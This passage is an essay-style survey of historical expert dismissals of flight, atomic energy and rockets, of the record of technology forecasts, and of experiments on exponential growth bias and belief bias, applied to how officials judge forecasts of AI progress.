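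The geometry is right, but a wing's lift also grows with the square of its speed. The larger machine can therefore carry its load by flying about 1.41 times as fast, which takes roughly 11 times the power for 8 times the weight. This requires a better engine but breaks no law of nature. Newcomb also said he would change his mind if someone discovered a metal so light and rigid that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. An aluminium sheet of that size weighs about 1.1 tonnes, so aluminium was nearly light enough but not stiff enough. The Wright brothers did not need such a metal, because they stretched cloth over a braced wooden frame.

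Newcomb returned to the subject in October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), he asked how a pilot could ever stop, since an aeroplane that slows down begins to fall. He had argued in 1901 that any engine failure would be fatal. Yet he could have known that the German engineer Otto Lilienthal, who died in a crash in 1896, had made some 2,000 flights in gliders, which have no engine.

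Simon Newcomb was less dogmatic about flight than his reputation suggests. According to Today in Science History, he also wrote in the 1903 article that people in the twentieth century would quite likely find natural forces to carry them between continents faster than any bird. His most famous verdict against flying machines covers only "known" substances, machines and forces, and only flight over long distances. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted it with those limits a few years later, but introduced it as a claim that heavier-than-air flight was a mechanical absurdity.

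In September 1933, Rutherford told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine", according to a *Times* report reproduced in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011). He had just described experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. Most of the protons missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. Rutherford was right about that process. According to an early biography, he went further and doubted that anyone would ever control atomic energy well enough to sell it.

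The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release atomic energy and played the possibility down because he dreaded the weapon that would follow. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also says he feared that the energy would be released before people had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford's public dismissal hid what he believed and would have misled any official who relied on it about a danger he clearly saw.

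The physicist Leo Szilard, who had recently fled Germany for London, read about the speech there. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalled that it set him thinking. While he was crossing Southampton Row, it occurred to him that an element that emitted two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. Eighty doublings turn one neutron into about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. He told the story twice with slightly different details, according to BBC's *A Point of View*.

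Szilard had no such element. He suspected beryllium, because other physicists had published a wrong value for the mass of helium. On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein examined Szilard's 1934 patent and found that it depended on particles for which there was no good evidence. He thinks it was reasonable to dismiss the idea before anyone discovered fission. Szilard nearly dismissed it himself, and on December 21, 1938, he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same month, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium, and within weeks Szilard cancelled his letter.

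Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, told a Senate committee on December 3, 1945 that a rocket with a range of 3,000 miles was "impossible today and will be impossible for many years". *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (Gainor, 2011) sets out his reasons. The German V-2 carried a ton of explosive about 200 miles, and Bush thought this was near the useful limit for a single-stage rocket. He also thought a longer-range missile would cost an enormous amount and be too inaccurate to trust with a scarce atomic bomb. Szilard and two other scientists spoke favourably of atomic missiles at the same hearings.

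The first American and Soviet intercontinental missiles flew in 1957, twelve years after Bush said they were "many years" away. Gainor defends the officials of the time, arguing that the weakness of early atomic bombs and the difficulty of building long-range rockets were good reasons to wait until 1954. By then engineers could make small thermonuclear warheads, powerful enough to destroy a target even if the missile missed by a wide margin. Bush had based his judgment on the warheads of 1945. His opinion had consequences that a magazine article would not, because he chaired the boards that coordinated military research. Gainor thinks Bush's criticisms alone were probably enough to discourage work on long-range missiles while money was tight.

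The most common version of Woolley's remark is the least accurate. In that version, the Astronomer Royal, Britain's most senior astronomer, called space travel "bunk" a few weeks before the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957. A letter to Times Higher Education corrected the wording, the date and the name, since some people credit the remark to Woolley's predecessor. Woolley made it in 1956, when he knew that scientists planned to launch small satellites. TIME's *Science* quotes him as calling interplanetary travel "utter bilge" and doubting that anybody would ever put up enough money for it. According to a longer quotation in Watson's *Reaching for the Stars*, he would rather have spent the money on telescopes.

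Woolley also said that going to the Moon would cost as much as a major war, which was a good estimate. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion, and the Korean War had cost the United States about $30 billion. He was wrong that nobody would pay, but that was a political question on which an astronomer had no special knowledge. Saying so did not hurt his reputation, and Pharos (1956), a columnist for *The Spectator*, thought he deserved a medal.

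### Failures of nerve and of imagination

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke divided such mistakes into two kinds in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a failure of nerve, the expert has all the relevant facts but refuses to accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for a decisive fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke's example of the second was the philosopher Auguste Comte, who declared in 1835 that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of. Within a few decades, astronomers were identifying the chemical elements in stars by analysing their light.

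Clarke saw Newcomb's error as a failure of nerve and Rutherford's as a failure of imagination. The details above mostly support him, since Lilienthal had flown before Newcomb wrote in 1901, and nobody knew of fission when Rutherford spoke in 1933. Woolley's error fits less well, because he misjudged what governments would want.

Clarke's distinction is useful because officials can correct only a failure of nerve in advance. They can ask which assumption a dismissal depends on and whether anyone has already shown it to be false. Anyone who asked this about Newcomb's argument would have found the gliders. Rutherford's audience could not have discovered fission this way, and their only protection was not to treat his "no" as certain. An official who ignores measurements of AI capabilities risks a failure of nerve, while a researcher who argues from the known limits of current methods risks a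 failure of imagination. Both labels apply only to doubters who turn out to be wrong, and Clarke's scheme does not cover people who expected too much of a technology.

### Confident forecasts that failed

Many forecasts of rapid AI progress have failed. In *The Shape of Automation* (1965), Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. Simon knew the field well, having helped to write one of the first AI programs, and he later won the Nobel prize in economics. In 1958 he and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, almost thirty years later than they had forecast.

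An older forecast, by the American historian Henry Adams, resembles current arguments about AI more closely. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how Adams inferred a general law of accelerating progress from his measurements of how fast coal output doubled. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal output had been doubling, but he wrongly assumed that the trend would continue and that everything else would follow it.

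Fisher and Severini argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society are mostly disagreeing about the history of technology. That would explain why one side cites Newcomb and Woolley while the other cites Simon and Adams. Both sets of examples are selected, so neither shows how often experts are wrong. People repeating the quotations also tend to leave out Newcomb's "known", Rutherford's "these processes" and Woolley's complaint about money, and each omission makes the speaker look more foolish.

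### What happens when people score every forecast

A fairer test scores every forecast in a list made before the results were known. Richard Albright did this in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), using one hundred technical innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. A panel of judges assessed each one and found that fewer than half had arrived in time. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. Albright linked the success in computing to long, steady trends in the cost and performance of components, which forecasters could extrapolate.

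In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Shannon Fye and colleagues compared nine attributes of forecasts from many sources to find what makes them accurate. Only the forecasting method and the length of time ahead made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would. Simon and Newell's chess forecast fits this pattern, since it was right about whether but wrong about when. Forecasters were also about as likely to expect an event too late as too early. If that holds generally, the record does not support the claim that forecasts are mostly hype or the claim that they are mostly too cautious.

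Karnofsky commissioned the research firm Arb Research to test whether predictions made decades ahead are useful, by collecting and scoring those that three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein, had made outside their fiction. Asimov and Clarke were right a little under half the time and Heinlein about a quarter. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky concluded that Asimov looked impressive, Heinlein looked bad, and long-range forecasting was not hopeless. He had a stake in that conclusion, since his case about AI depends on such forecasts.

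The programmer Dan Luu found much lower accuracy in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022). He read the predictions of well-known futurists, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Michio Kaku, and the futurists he could score were right about 10% of the time or less. He also thought that Karnofsky and Arb had graded too generously. By his count, people who knew a field in depth, such as early Microsoft executives writing about computing, did far better.

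The scorers chose different people and counted successes differently. Suppose a futurist makes 100 predictions. Ten come true as stated and on time, 20 come true years late, 15 come true only on a loose reading, and 55 fail. A strict judge would score this futurist at 10% and a lenient one at 45%. In a real case, Kurzweil judged 86% of his 1999 predictions for 2009 correct or essentially correct, while outside volunteers who scored the same set found far fewer correct.

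A forecaster's hit rate also depends on how difficult the predictions are. Someone who predicts that computers will get cheaper will score better than someone who predicts a cure for ageing, even though most people already expect cheaper computers. A fair scoring method would compare each forecast with what an informed person at the time would have expected, but few studies attempt this.

The earlier calculation showed that giving claims a 1% chance is better than saying "I don't know" unless more than about 15% of them come true. Most of the lenient scores are well above that threshold, and Luu's are below it. But the studies mix strange forecasts with ordinary ones, so we can't tell from them how often the strange ones came true. They are better evidence against two extreme views, that long-range forecasts are worthless and that a famous futurist's confidence means much. Albright's result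 also gives some support to people who extend measured trends in computing to predict the performance of machines, but not to predict their effects on society.

### The uranium warning, 1939 to 1941

Governments have occasionally received warnings as strange as the one about AI, and their papers show how they responded. In 1932 Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic war and took it as fiction. When news of fission reached American physicists in January 1939, he recalled, Wells's predictions "appeared suddenly real". He wanted physicists to keep their results secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons, answered "Nuts!", and explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that people may die of it.

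Fermi and Szilard both considered themselves cautious, but Fermi thought caution meant playing down something that would probably not happen, while Szilard thought it meant preparing in case it did. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses this exchange to argue that AI is dangerous. It moves quickly from Szilard's 1933 idea of a nuclear chain reaction to Fermi's reply, which came more than five years later, after the discovery of fission. Before that discovery, Fermi's estimate of 10% would have been far too high.

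In July Szilard drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed on August 2. The economist Alexander Sachs delivered it two months later, in October, and within days Roosevelt appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards. The sums in the government's own history, Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, show that the long delay came afterwards.

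| Date | Step | Money |
|---|---|---|
| March 1939 | Fermi briefs the Navy, which asks him to keep it informed | None |
| February 1940 | The Army and Navy pay for materials | $6,000 |
| November 1940 | Columbia University signs the first research contract | $40,000 |
| November 1941 | Sixteen projects are under way | About $300,000 in total |

By the last of these dates, MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which worked on radar, had a budget of several million dollars.

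Szilard recalled that at the committee's first meeting, the Army's representative said a new weapon usually needs two wars to prove itself, and that troop morale wins wars anyway. The physicist Eugene Wigner politely replied that, in that case, perhaps the Army's budget should be cut. The officer then promised the $2,000 that Szilard wanted for graphite. Szilard told these stories about twenty years later and made himself the hero of most of them, but the official funding figures support his complaint about the pace of the work.

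Fear of blame was a problem as well as ridicule. In June 1940 Briggs opened a meeting of scientific advisers by telling them that he would dissolve their group when it ended. His reason was that if the government spent half a million dollars and no chain reaction followed, Congress might investigate, and it would look bad that the advice had come from foreigners and recent citizens. Szilard says that work then stopped for six months. Briggs could have acted this way without thinking the idea absurd, if he saw that he would be blamed for a wasted project but not for a slow one.

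The MAUD Committee (1941), a group of scientists whom the British government had asked to study the bomb, reported that it too had started "with more skepticism than belief". By the time it reported, it had calculated that about 25 lb of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most readily, would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that a factory able to supply three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

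Officials could ignore even this. The British sent their papers to Briggs and heard almost nothing back. In the Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, the physicist Mark Oliphant recounts flying to Washington in August 1941 and finding that Briggs had put the papers in his safe without showing them to his committee. Oliphant then pressed the case with American scientists in person.

A draft had already reached Bush by another route in July. Bush, who would be so doubtful about missiles four years later, acted quickly this time. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, he took the British findings to Roosevelt on October 9 without waiting for an American review to confirm them. His deputy, James Conant, had wanted to shelve uranium work until after the war, but in September he said he now had before him "plans for making a definite, highly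 effective weapon" (quoted in Nuclear Museum, 2014). The government decided to enlarge the programme in December 1941, 28 months after Einstein signed the letter.

*The MAUD Report*, from the Department of Energy, credits the change to these concrete plans and to the high standing in Washington of the people who wrote them. The British report also reminded the Americans that Germans had discovered fission and were working on uranium. Some of the earlier doubt was reasonable, because the evidence had since improved. Einstein's letter had described a bomb that might be too heavy for an aeroplane to carry, while the British described one that a bomber could deliver. The delay between July 1940 and July 1941 is harder to excuse, because a few thousand dollars' worth of experiments would have reduced the uncertainty, and Briggs's committee was slow to fund even those.

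### Asteroids and the giggle factor

Astronomers who warned of asteroid and comet impacts could calculate the risk fairly well, but the subject made people laugh, an effect the astronomers called the "giggle factor". In January 1994 Clark Chapman and David Morrison published an estimate in *Nature* that an American's lifetime chance of dying from an impact was about 1 in 20,000, similar to the chance of dying in an air crash. The figure surprises people because no recorded impact has killed large numbers, but nearly all of the risk comes from very rare impacts that would kill a large share of humanity.

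In July 1994 more than 20 fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter over about a week, leaving dark scars, some as large as the Earth. Astronomers had predicted the collision more than a year ahead, so they were watching through telescopes around the world. That same week, a committee of the House of Representatives told NASA to plan a catalogue of large objects whose orbits bring them near the Earth. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of those more than a kilometre across within ten years, and it reached that goal only slightly late.

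The comet barely changed the estimated risk to the Earth, which astronomers had based on craters and counts of asteroids, but it gave people an example of an impact. As the absurdity heuristic would predict, an impact no longer seemed like only the plot of a film. This supports the view that societies respond to threats they can see. However, Congress had begun to take an interest before the comet. It asked NASA for a study in 1990, and NASA had a proposal for a survey ready by 1992, so the spectacle helped a plan that already existed.

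The request was also easy to grant. A survey cost a few million dollars a year, no industry lost money by it, and nobody defended the threat. The comet hit another planet, so people saw a full-scale demonstration that harmed no one. Officials who hope for a similar demonstration from AI may get one that does harm, or one that people dispute.

The uranium scientists persuaded officials with a design that included cost estimates and came from people the president's advisers trusted. The astronomers persuaded them with a collision that anyone could see on television. Neither group changed officials' minds by making a better argument for taking strange ideas seriously.

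### Arguing from past false alarms

Many people respond to warnings about AI by listing earlier panics that came to nothing. Scott Alexander examines this reasoning in *Desperately Trying to Fathom the Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), named after a popular comparison of AI fears to old fears that coffee would ruin society. He first objects that people have also worried about things that did happen, so the coffee example cannot show which group AI belongs to. He then looks for a better version of the argument. The coffee story does show that frightened people can be mistaken, but nobody had denied that. One story is far too little evidence that such fears are usually mistaken, and a longer list would have to include the fears that came true.

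A complete list of past alarms would be useful. Suppose somebody finds 20 that resemble the one about AI, and all 20 were false. The rule applied to the sunrise in the previous section gives the next alarm a 1 in 22 chance of being true, or about 4.5%. That is less than half of Fermi's 10%, but Rabi would still have objected to calling it remote. If the search had missed five alarms that came true, the chance would rise to 6 in 27, or about 22%. Either figure is only a prior, which still has to be updated with what people have measured about AI.

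The count also includes some alarms that look false because people acted on them. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the worst damage never came. Alarms about human extinction are a separate problem, because nobody would be left to record a true one. Survivors would find only false alarms about extinction, however high the risk had been.

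A precaution can be reasonable even if the threat turns out to be a false alarm. Szilard and the British feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Near the end of the war, the Allies learned that Germany had never come close. But in 1941 Szilard and the British knew that German scientists had discovered fission and had set aside part of a major institute in Berlin for uranium research, and that evidence justified their fear.

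Past false alarms count most against a new forecast when the same kind of forecaster has failed repeatedly with the same method. Simon's failure is more relevant to AI than the coffee example is, because he was an AI researcher extrapolating from early successes with a few programs. It is a good reason to discount an AI researcher's confidence about dates, but a weaker reason to discount a trend that other people can measure, since in 1965 Simon had no comparable series of results to extend. However, Adams did have such a series, for coal, and he was also wrong.

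## Laboratory experiments on growth and unwelcome conclusions

Henry Adams watched coal output double and extended the curve much too far. In laboratory experiments, most people make the opposite error and expect too little growth, which is called exponential growth bias. The bias appears in questions about pollution and savings accounts, where the right answer is not threatening and is no stranger than the wrong one. It could therefore make voters and officials slow to recognise AI progress even if they had no other reason to resist the idea.

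### Extending a curve by eye

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index for the years 1970 to 1974 and asked for an intuitive estimate of its value in 1979. The yearly values were 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. The index multiplied by about 2.7 each year, so at that rate it should reach about 22,000 in 1979. Nine in ten people gave less than half that figure.

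A follow-up, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, expresses the error as a growth rate. When a series grew by a factor of e^b at each step, people continued it roughly as if it grew by a factor of e^(βb), with β typically below 0.2. For the pollution index b is 1, so even someone with a β of 0.2 would continue the series as though it grew by 22% a year instead of 172%, and would predict about 400 for 1979. Showing people a longer stretch of the series did not help.

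Changing the presentation helps. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people did considerably better when they saw a falling series, such as land per person, instead of a rising one, such as people per square mile. But only about a quarter of those who worked from numbers gave answers that met the statistical standard. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people on scatterplots. Participants extended straight trends precisely but underestimated exponential ones when the points were noisy, as AI benchmark results are.

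The scale of a graph also affects how well people predict growth. On a logarithmic axis, each step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people extended epidemic curves during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their predictions were far too low on ordinary axes and much closer on logarithmic ones. METR has published its AI time horizons on both kinds of axis, so two officials could form quite different expectations from the same data.

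### What a straight line misses

Suppose an AI capability doubles every four months. After two years, or six doublings, it is 64 times as large. Someone who sees it rise from 1 to 2 in the first four months, and assumes it will keep adding 1 every four months, expects it to be 7 times as large.

A sensible forecaster would replace the first line before two years had passed. The table shows what happens if they draw a new one every four months, based on the most recent growth.

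| When the forecaster draws the line | Level at that time | Forecast for month 24 | True level (64) divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | 2 | 7 | 9.1 |
| Month 8 | 4 | 12 | 5.3 |
| Month 12 | 8 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Month 16 | 16 | 32 | 2.0 |
| Month 20 | 32 | 48 | 1.3 |

All the forecasts are too low, though the last is only slightly low. An official who follows AI closely and revises their forecasts every few months might never be badly wrong about the next release, but would still greatly underestimate the systems that exist when a law drafted today takes effect.

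### Experiments with money

Economists have measured the bias with questions about loans and savings, where people have had practice and mistakes cost them money. Stango and Zinman found in *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink* that when a loan's repayments implied an annual interest rate of 50%, the typical consumer underestimated it by about 30 percentage points. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), they found that more biased households borrow more and save less, after allowing for many other differences between households.

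In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, Levy and Tasoff tested 569 adults from a representative American panel on compound growth. They paid participants up to 80 cents for each accurate answer, gave them a week to finish at home, and let them use any tools they liked. One question was what $100 would be worth after 20 periods at 10% interest per period. The correct answer is $673, but someone who forgets that interest earns interest would say $300.

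Levy and Tasoff summarised each person's answers with a number α, which measures how much compounding the person takes into account. For a constant interest rate i over T periods, the model assumes that people expect one dollar to become

(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α)iT

This formula gives the correct compound growth when α = 1 and linear growth when α = 0. A third of the participants had an α of almost exactly zero, and only 4% were accurate. About three-quarters could work out the interest for a single period, so most understood percentages but made mistakes with compounding. In the AI capability example, i is 1 and T is 6. Someone with an α of 0.5 would expect the capability to grow about 14-fold, much closer to the linear answer of 7 than to the correct answer of 64.

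Education made no difference to the bias, and neither did an interactive graph of the growth. The 6% who reported using an online calculator did much better, although they may have been more careful people to begin with. A government ministry has analysts with spreadsheets, so it need not rely on intuition. But somebody has to ask for the projection, and people who feel sure of their own estimate have little reason to. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, participants paid for accuracy strongly overestimated how accurate they had been.

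### The coronavirus experiments

The COVID-19 pandemic let psychologists study the bias using the spread of a real and frightening disease. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies conducted with Americans in the second half of March 2020.

Lammers and his colleagues first asked people for the number of American cases on each of the previous five days. On average, the answers rose in a nearly straight line and understated the growth by 45.7%. People guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they knew the outbreak was large but underestimated how fast it was growing. Conservatives understated the growth more than liberals did. The researchers link this to President Trump's remarks at the time, though a correlation with ideology cannot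 show that the remarks caused it.

In the second study, half of the participants first read three sentences explaining that many people wrongly assume steady growth, and that cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates curved upwards more than those of the other half, and they supported social distancing more. In the third study, all participants learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. Half of them made four intermediate estimates first, and their final estimates were on average 173% higher than those of the other half. They also supported distancing and a lockdown more. Both increases in support were statistically significant, with P values of 0.019 and 0.024, but the article does not report how large they were.

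Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the third study with 124 German students in November 2020. They expected less bias, because the students had recently studied mathematics at school and had heard about exponential growth for months, but they found about as much as in the original study. Students who were told to keep doubling, and had space to write down the steps, gave estimates 142% higher than those of the other students.

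The effect on policy opinions held up less well. Approval of limits on social contact rose, but approval of closing restaurants, wearing masks and teaching partly online did not change significantly. If the instructions had no effect on any of four unrelated opinions, at least one change would still appear statistically significant about 19% of the time. Jäckle and Ettensperger also re-examined the American data and concluded that 10% to 15% of those participants had probably answered carelessly. Careless answers tended to be very high, which raised the averages. The misperception is well supported, but the evidence that correcting it changes people's political opinions is limited to small and uneven effects.

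Living through fast growth does not seem to stop people from underestimating it. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, tested people around the world and found more of this bias in countries where the COVID-19 outbreak was further along. People who saw past cases as raw numbers were less biased than people who saw a graph.

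Wording also changes the size of the error. *Intuition and exponential growth* describes an imaginary outbreak that starts with 974 cases and runs for 30 days. Some participants saw the daily growth rate, and others saw the equivalent doubling time. Both groups estimated how many cases the country would avoid by slowing the spread.

| Question and wording | Correct answer | Median estimate | Share showing the bias |
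|---|---|---|---|
| Slow spread, 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Slow spread, doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| Fast spread, 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Fast spread, doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |
| Cases avoided, from 26% to 9% a day | 986,330 | 8,600 | 94% |
| Cases avoided, from 3-day to 8-day doubling | 984,271 | 82,000 | 87% |

People did worst on the question closest to policy, which was how much slowing the growth would help. When growth was described as a rate, the median estimate was too low by a factor of more than 100. A related experiment, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, had people estimate how much time the same measures would gain. The measures would delay the millionth case by about 50 days, and the median answer was correct. Someone who wants officials to see the value of slowing AI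 development might therefore do better to describe the months it would gain than the capabilities it would postpone.

### When the curve bends

In these experiments, a low answer is wrong because the researchers decided that growth would continue, but outside the laboratory it often doesn't. Jäckle and Ettensperger told their students that the United States had 50,000 confirmed infections on March 25, 2020, twice as many as three days earlier, and asked for the number on April 9. Five more doublings give 1.6 million, but the real count that day was below 500,000. A student who guessed 600,000 would have shown exponential growth bias, yet come much closer to the real count than one who did the sum correctly. Infections grew more slowly partly because people had begun to stay at home, so the lower count hardly justifies having ignored the curve in March. But many growing quantities do level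 off, so a habit of guessing low may be reasonable.

Researchers disagree about whether AI is another case of people failing to understand exponential growth. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani's *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons and found that the fastest growth was already over. The paper did not offer this as a firm forecast and aimed mainly to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were. Later results have not shown a slowdown. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score on the Remote Labor Index, although that index measures something different from time horizons. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that people may be misunderstanding exponential growth in AI. It projects that, with a seven-month doubling time, systems in 2030 would be roughly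 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, but acknowledges that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks.

That suggestion is an inference from the older experiments. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that shows people a series of AI results, asks them to extend it, and compares their answers with what happened next. It would be cheap, and it would improve on the coronavirus studies because researchers could wait a few months and score the answers against real results instead of an assumed curve.

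### Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

Exponential growth bias is an error about quantities. The argument about AI and absurdity also needs evidence that people reject sound reasoning when they dislike or disbelieve where it leads. Psychologists have studied this with syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Here is one of the type that Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard used in 1983:

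- No nutritional things are inexpensive.
- Some vitamin tablets are inexpensive.
- Therefore, some vitamin tablets are not nutritional.

The conclusion sounds wrong to most people, but it follows. If nothing nutritional is inexpensive, the inexpensive tablets cannot be nutritional. Compare it with an argument that sounds better:

- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
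- Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

This conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, both premises would hold and the conclusion would be false.

Evans and his colleagues told students to assume that the premises were true and to judge only whether the conclusion had to follow. The students accepted these shares of the arguments:

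| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion follows | 89% | 56% |
| The conclusion does not follow | 71% | 10% |

This effect of a conclusion's believability on how people judge an argument's logic is called belief bias. The students rejected 44% of the valid arguments whose conclusions they found unbelievable, but only 11% of those whose conclusions they believed. An official who rejected a sound argument about AI because its conclusion seemed unbelievable would be showing the same bias.

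In the same figures, an argument's validity changed the acceptance rate by 46 points when the conclusion was unbelievable and by only 18 points when it was believable. One interpretation is that people accept believable conclusions with little scrutiny but examine unbelievable ones, in which case disbelief would make them reason more carefully. Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit challenged that interpretation in 2010, arguing that believability mostly changes how willing people are to answer "valid", not how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

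It is often rational to doubt an argument because its conclusion is unbelievable, provided that the doubt is about a specific premise. If a conclusion follows from two premises that each have a 90% probability, its probability must be at least 80%, because there is at most a 20% chance that at least one premise is false. To be consistent, someone who gives the conclusion 5% has to lower their probability for at least one premise. The students' doubt was a mistake because their instructions told them to take the premises as given, but a legislator may reject any premise. Later measurements can test a specific objection such as "AI progress will slow down before then", but not the objection that "the argument must be wrong somewhere".

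### Studies that disagree with their readers

Scientists also judge evidence by its conclusion. Jonathan Koehler tested this in two studies published in 1993. In the first, advanced graduate students in the sciences read background information that led them to believe one side of an invented scientific question, then rated research reports. They rated reports more highly when the reports agreed with their new belief, and the difference was larger when the belief was stronger. In the second, practising scientists on opposite sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception rated reports on that subject, with the same result.

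Koehler did not conclude that the scientists were irrational. Suppose a reader thinks that half of all studies are good and give the right answer 90% of the time, and that the rest are worthless and give either answer at random. The reader gives a surprising claim a 5% probability, and then a study supports it. Because the claim is probably false, the reader should expect a good study to support it only 14% of the time, while a worthless one would support it half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this study is good falls from 50% to 22%, so the reader is right to rate it lower.

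Taken at its original value, the study should raise the probability of the claim from 5% to 11%. That calculation already allows for the possibility that the study is worthless. If the reader first marks the study down to 22% because its result was surprising, and then updates using that lower rating, the probability rises only to 7%. This mistake counts the reader's prior twice and is hard to notice. The difference is small after one study, but it accumulates. After five independent studies with the same result, the correct probability is 78%, but a reader who marked down each study this way would be at 24%.

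Koehler found that the scientists' beliefs affected their overall verdicts, such as whether the method was sound, more than specific judgements, such as whether subjects had been properly assigned to groups. Whether an experiment was well designed does not depend on its result, so an official who doubts a surprising report on AI capabilities could ask a reviewer to assess the tasks, the scoring and the human comparison before seeing the result.

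### Disliking the remedy

People may also resist a conclusion because it is unwelcome. Judging evidence this way is called motivated reasoning. It differs from belief bias, since a person can find a conclusion believable and still wish it were false. In a 1992 experiment, Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students test their saliva with a paper strip that would supposedly show whether they lacked an enzyme. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed. Students told that an unchanged strip meant a health risk took longer to accept the result than students told it was good news, and more of them repeated the test.

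For officials, the unwelcome part of a forecast about AI may be what they would have to do about it. In 2014 Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay studied what they called solution aversion, a tendency to doubt that a problem exists when one dislikes the proposed remedy. In one experiment, Americans read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, together with a policy response. When the response was government regulation, such as a tax on emissions, 22% of Republicans agreed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When it was free-market technology, 55% did. The remedy made no difference to Democrats. In another experiment, people who favoured gun control thought violent burglary was less common when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

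The climate forecast was identical in both versions, so the remedy caused the change. But motivated reasoning is only one explanation. If a Republican thinks that supporters of regulation exaggerate problems to get it passed, he has reason to trust the statement less when it comes with a tax, much as the investor had reason to discount de Forest's predictions about radio. The experiment cannot distinguish people who do not want the problem to be real from people who distrust whoever is describing it.

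If solution aversion works the same way for AI, forecasts paired with calls for a pause or heavy regulation should persuade some listeners less than the same forecasts paired with calls for research funding or tests before release. Disbelief would also be harder to interpret, because a legislator who calls rapid AI progress absurd in a debate on a moratorium might find it plausible in a debate on military spending.

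### Does skill with numbers protect people?

Officials who are good with data might be better at resisting these pressures. *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, which Dan Kahan and three colleagues first circulated in 2013, tested whether numerical skill helps people in this way. The researchers gave about half of their 1,111 American participants a table of invented results for a skin cream. In one version, 223 of the patients who used the cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 of those who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. The largest number makes the cream look effective, but only 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of non-users. Most people got this wrong, though those with better numerical skills got it right more often.

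The other half saw the same numbers, but labelled as a comparison of crime in cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns and cities that had not. These participants did better when the correct answer suited their politics, and the gap was widest among the most numerate. Kahan argues that the wrong answer is easier to reach, and that numerate people accept it if it is welcome but otherwise keep checking until they find the error.

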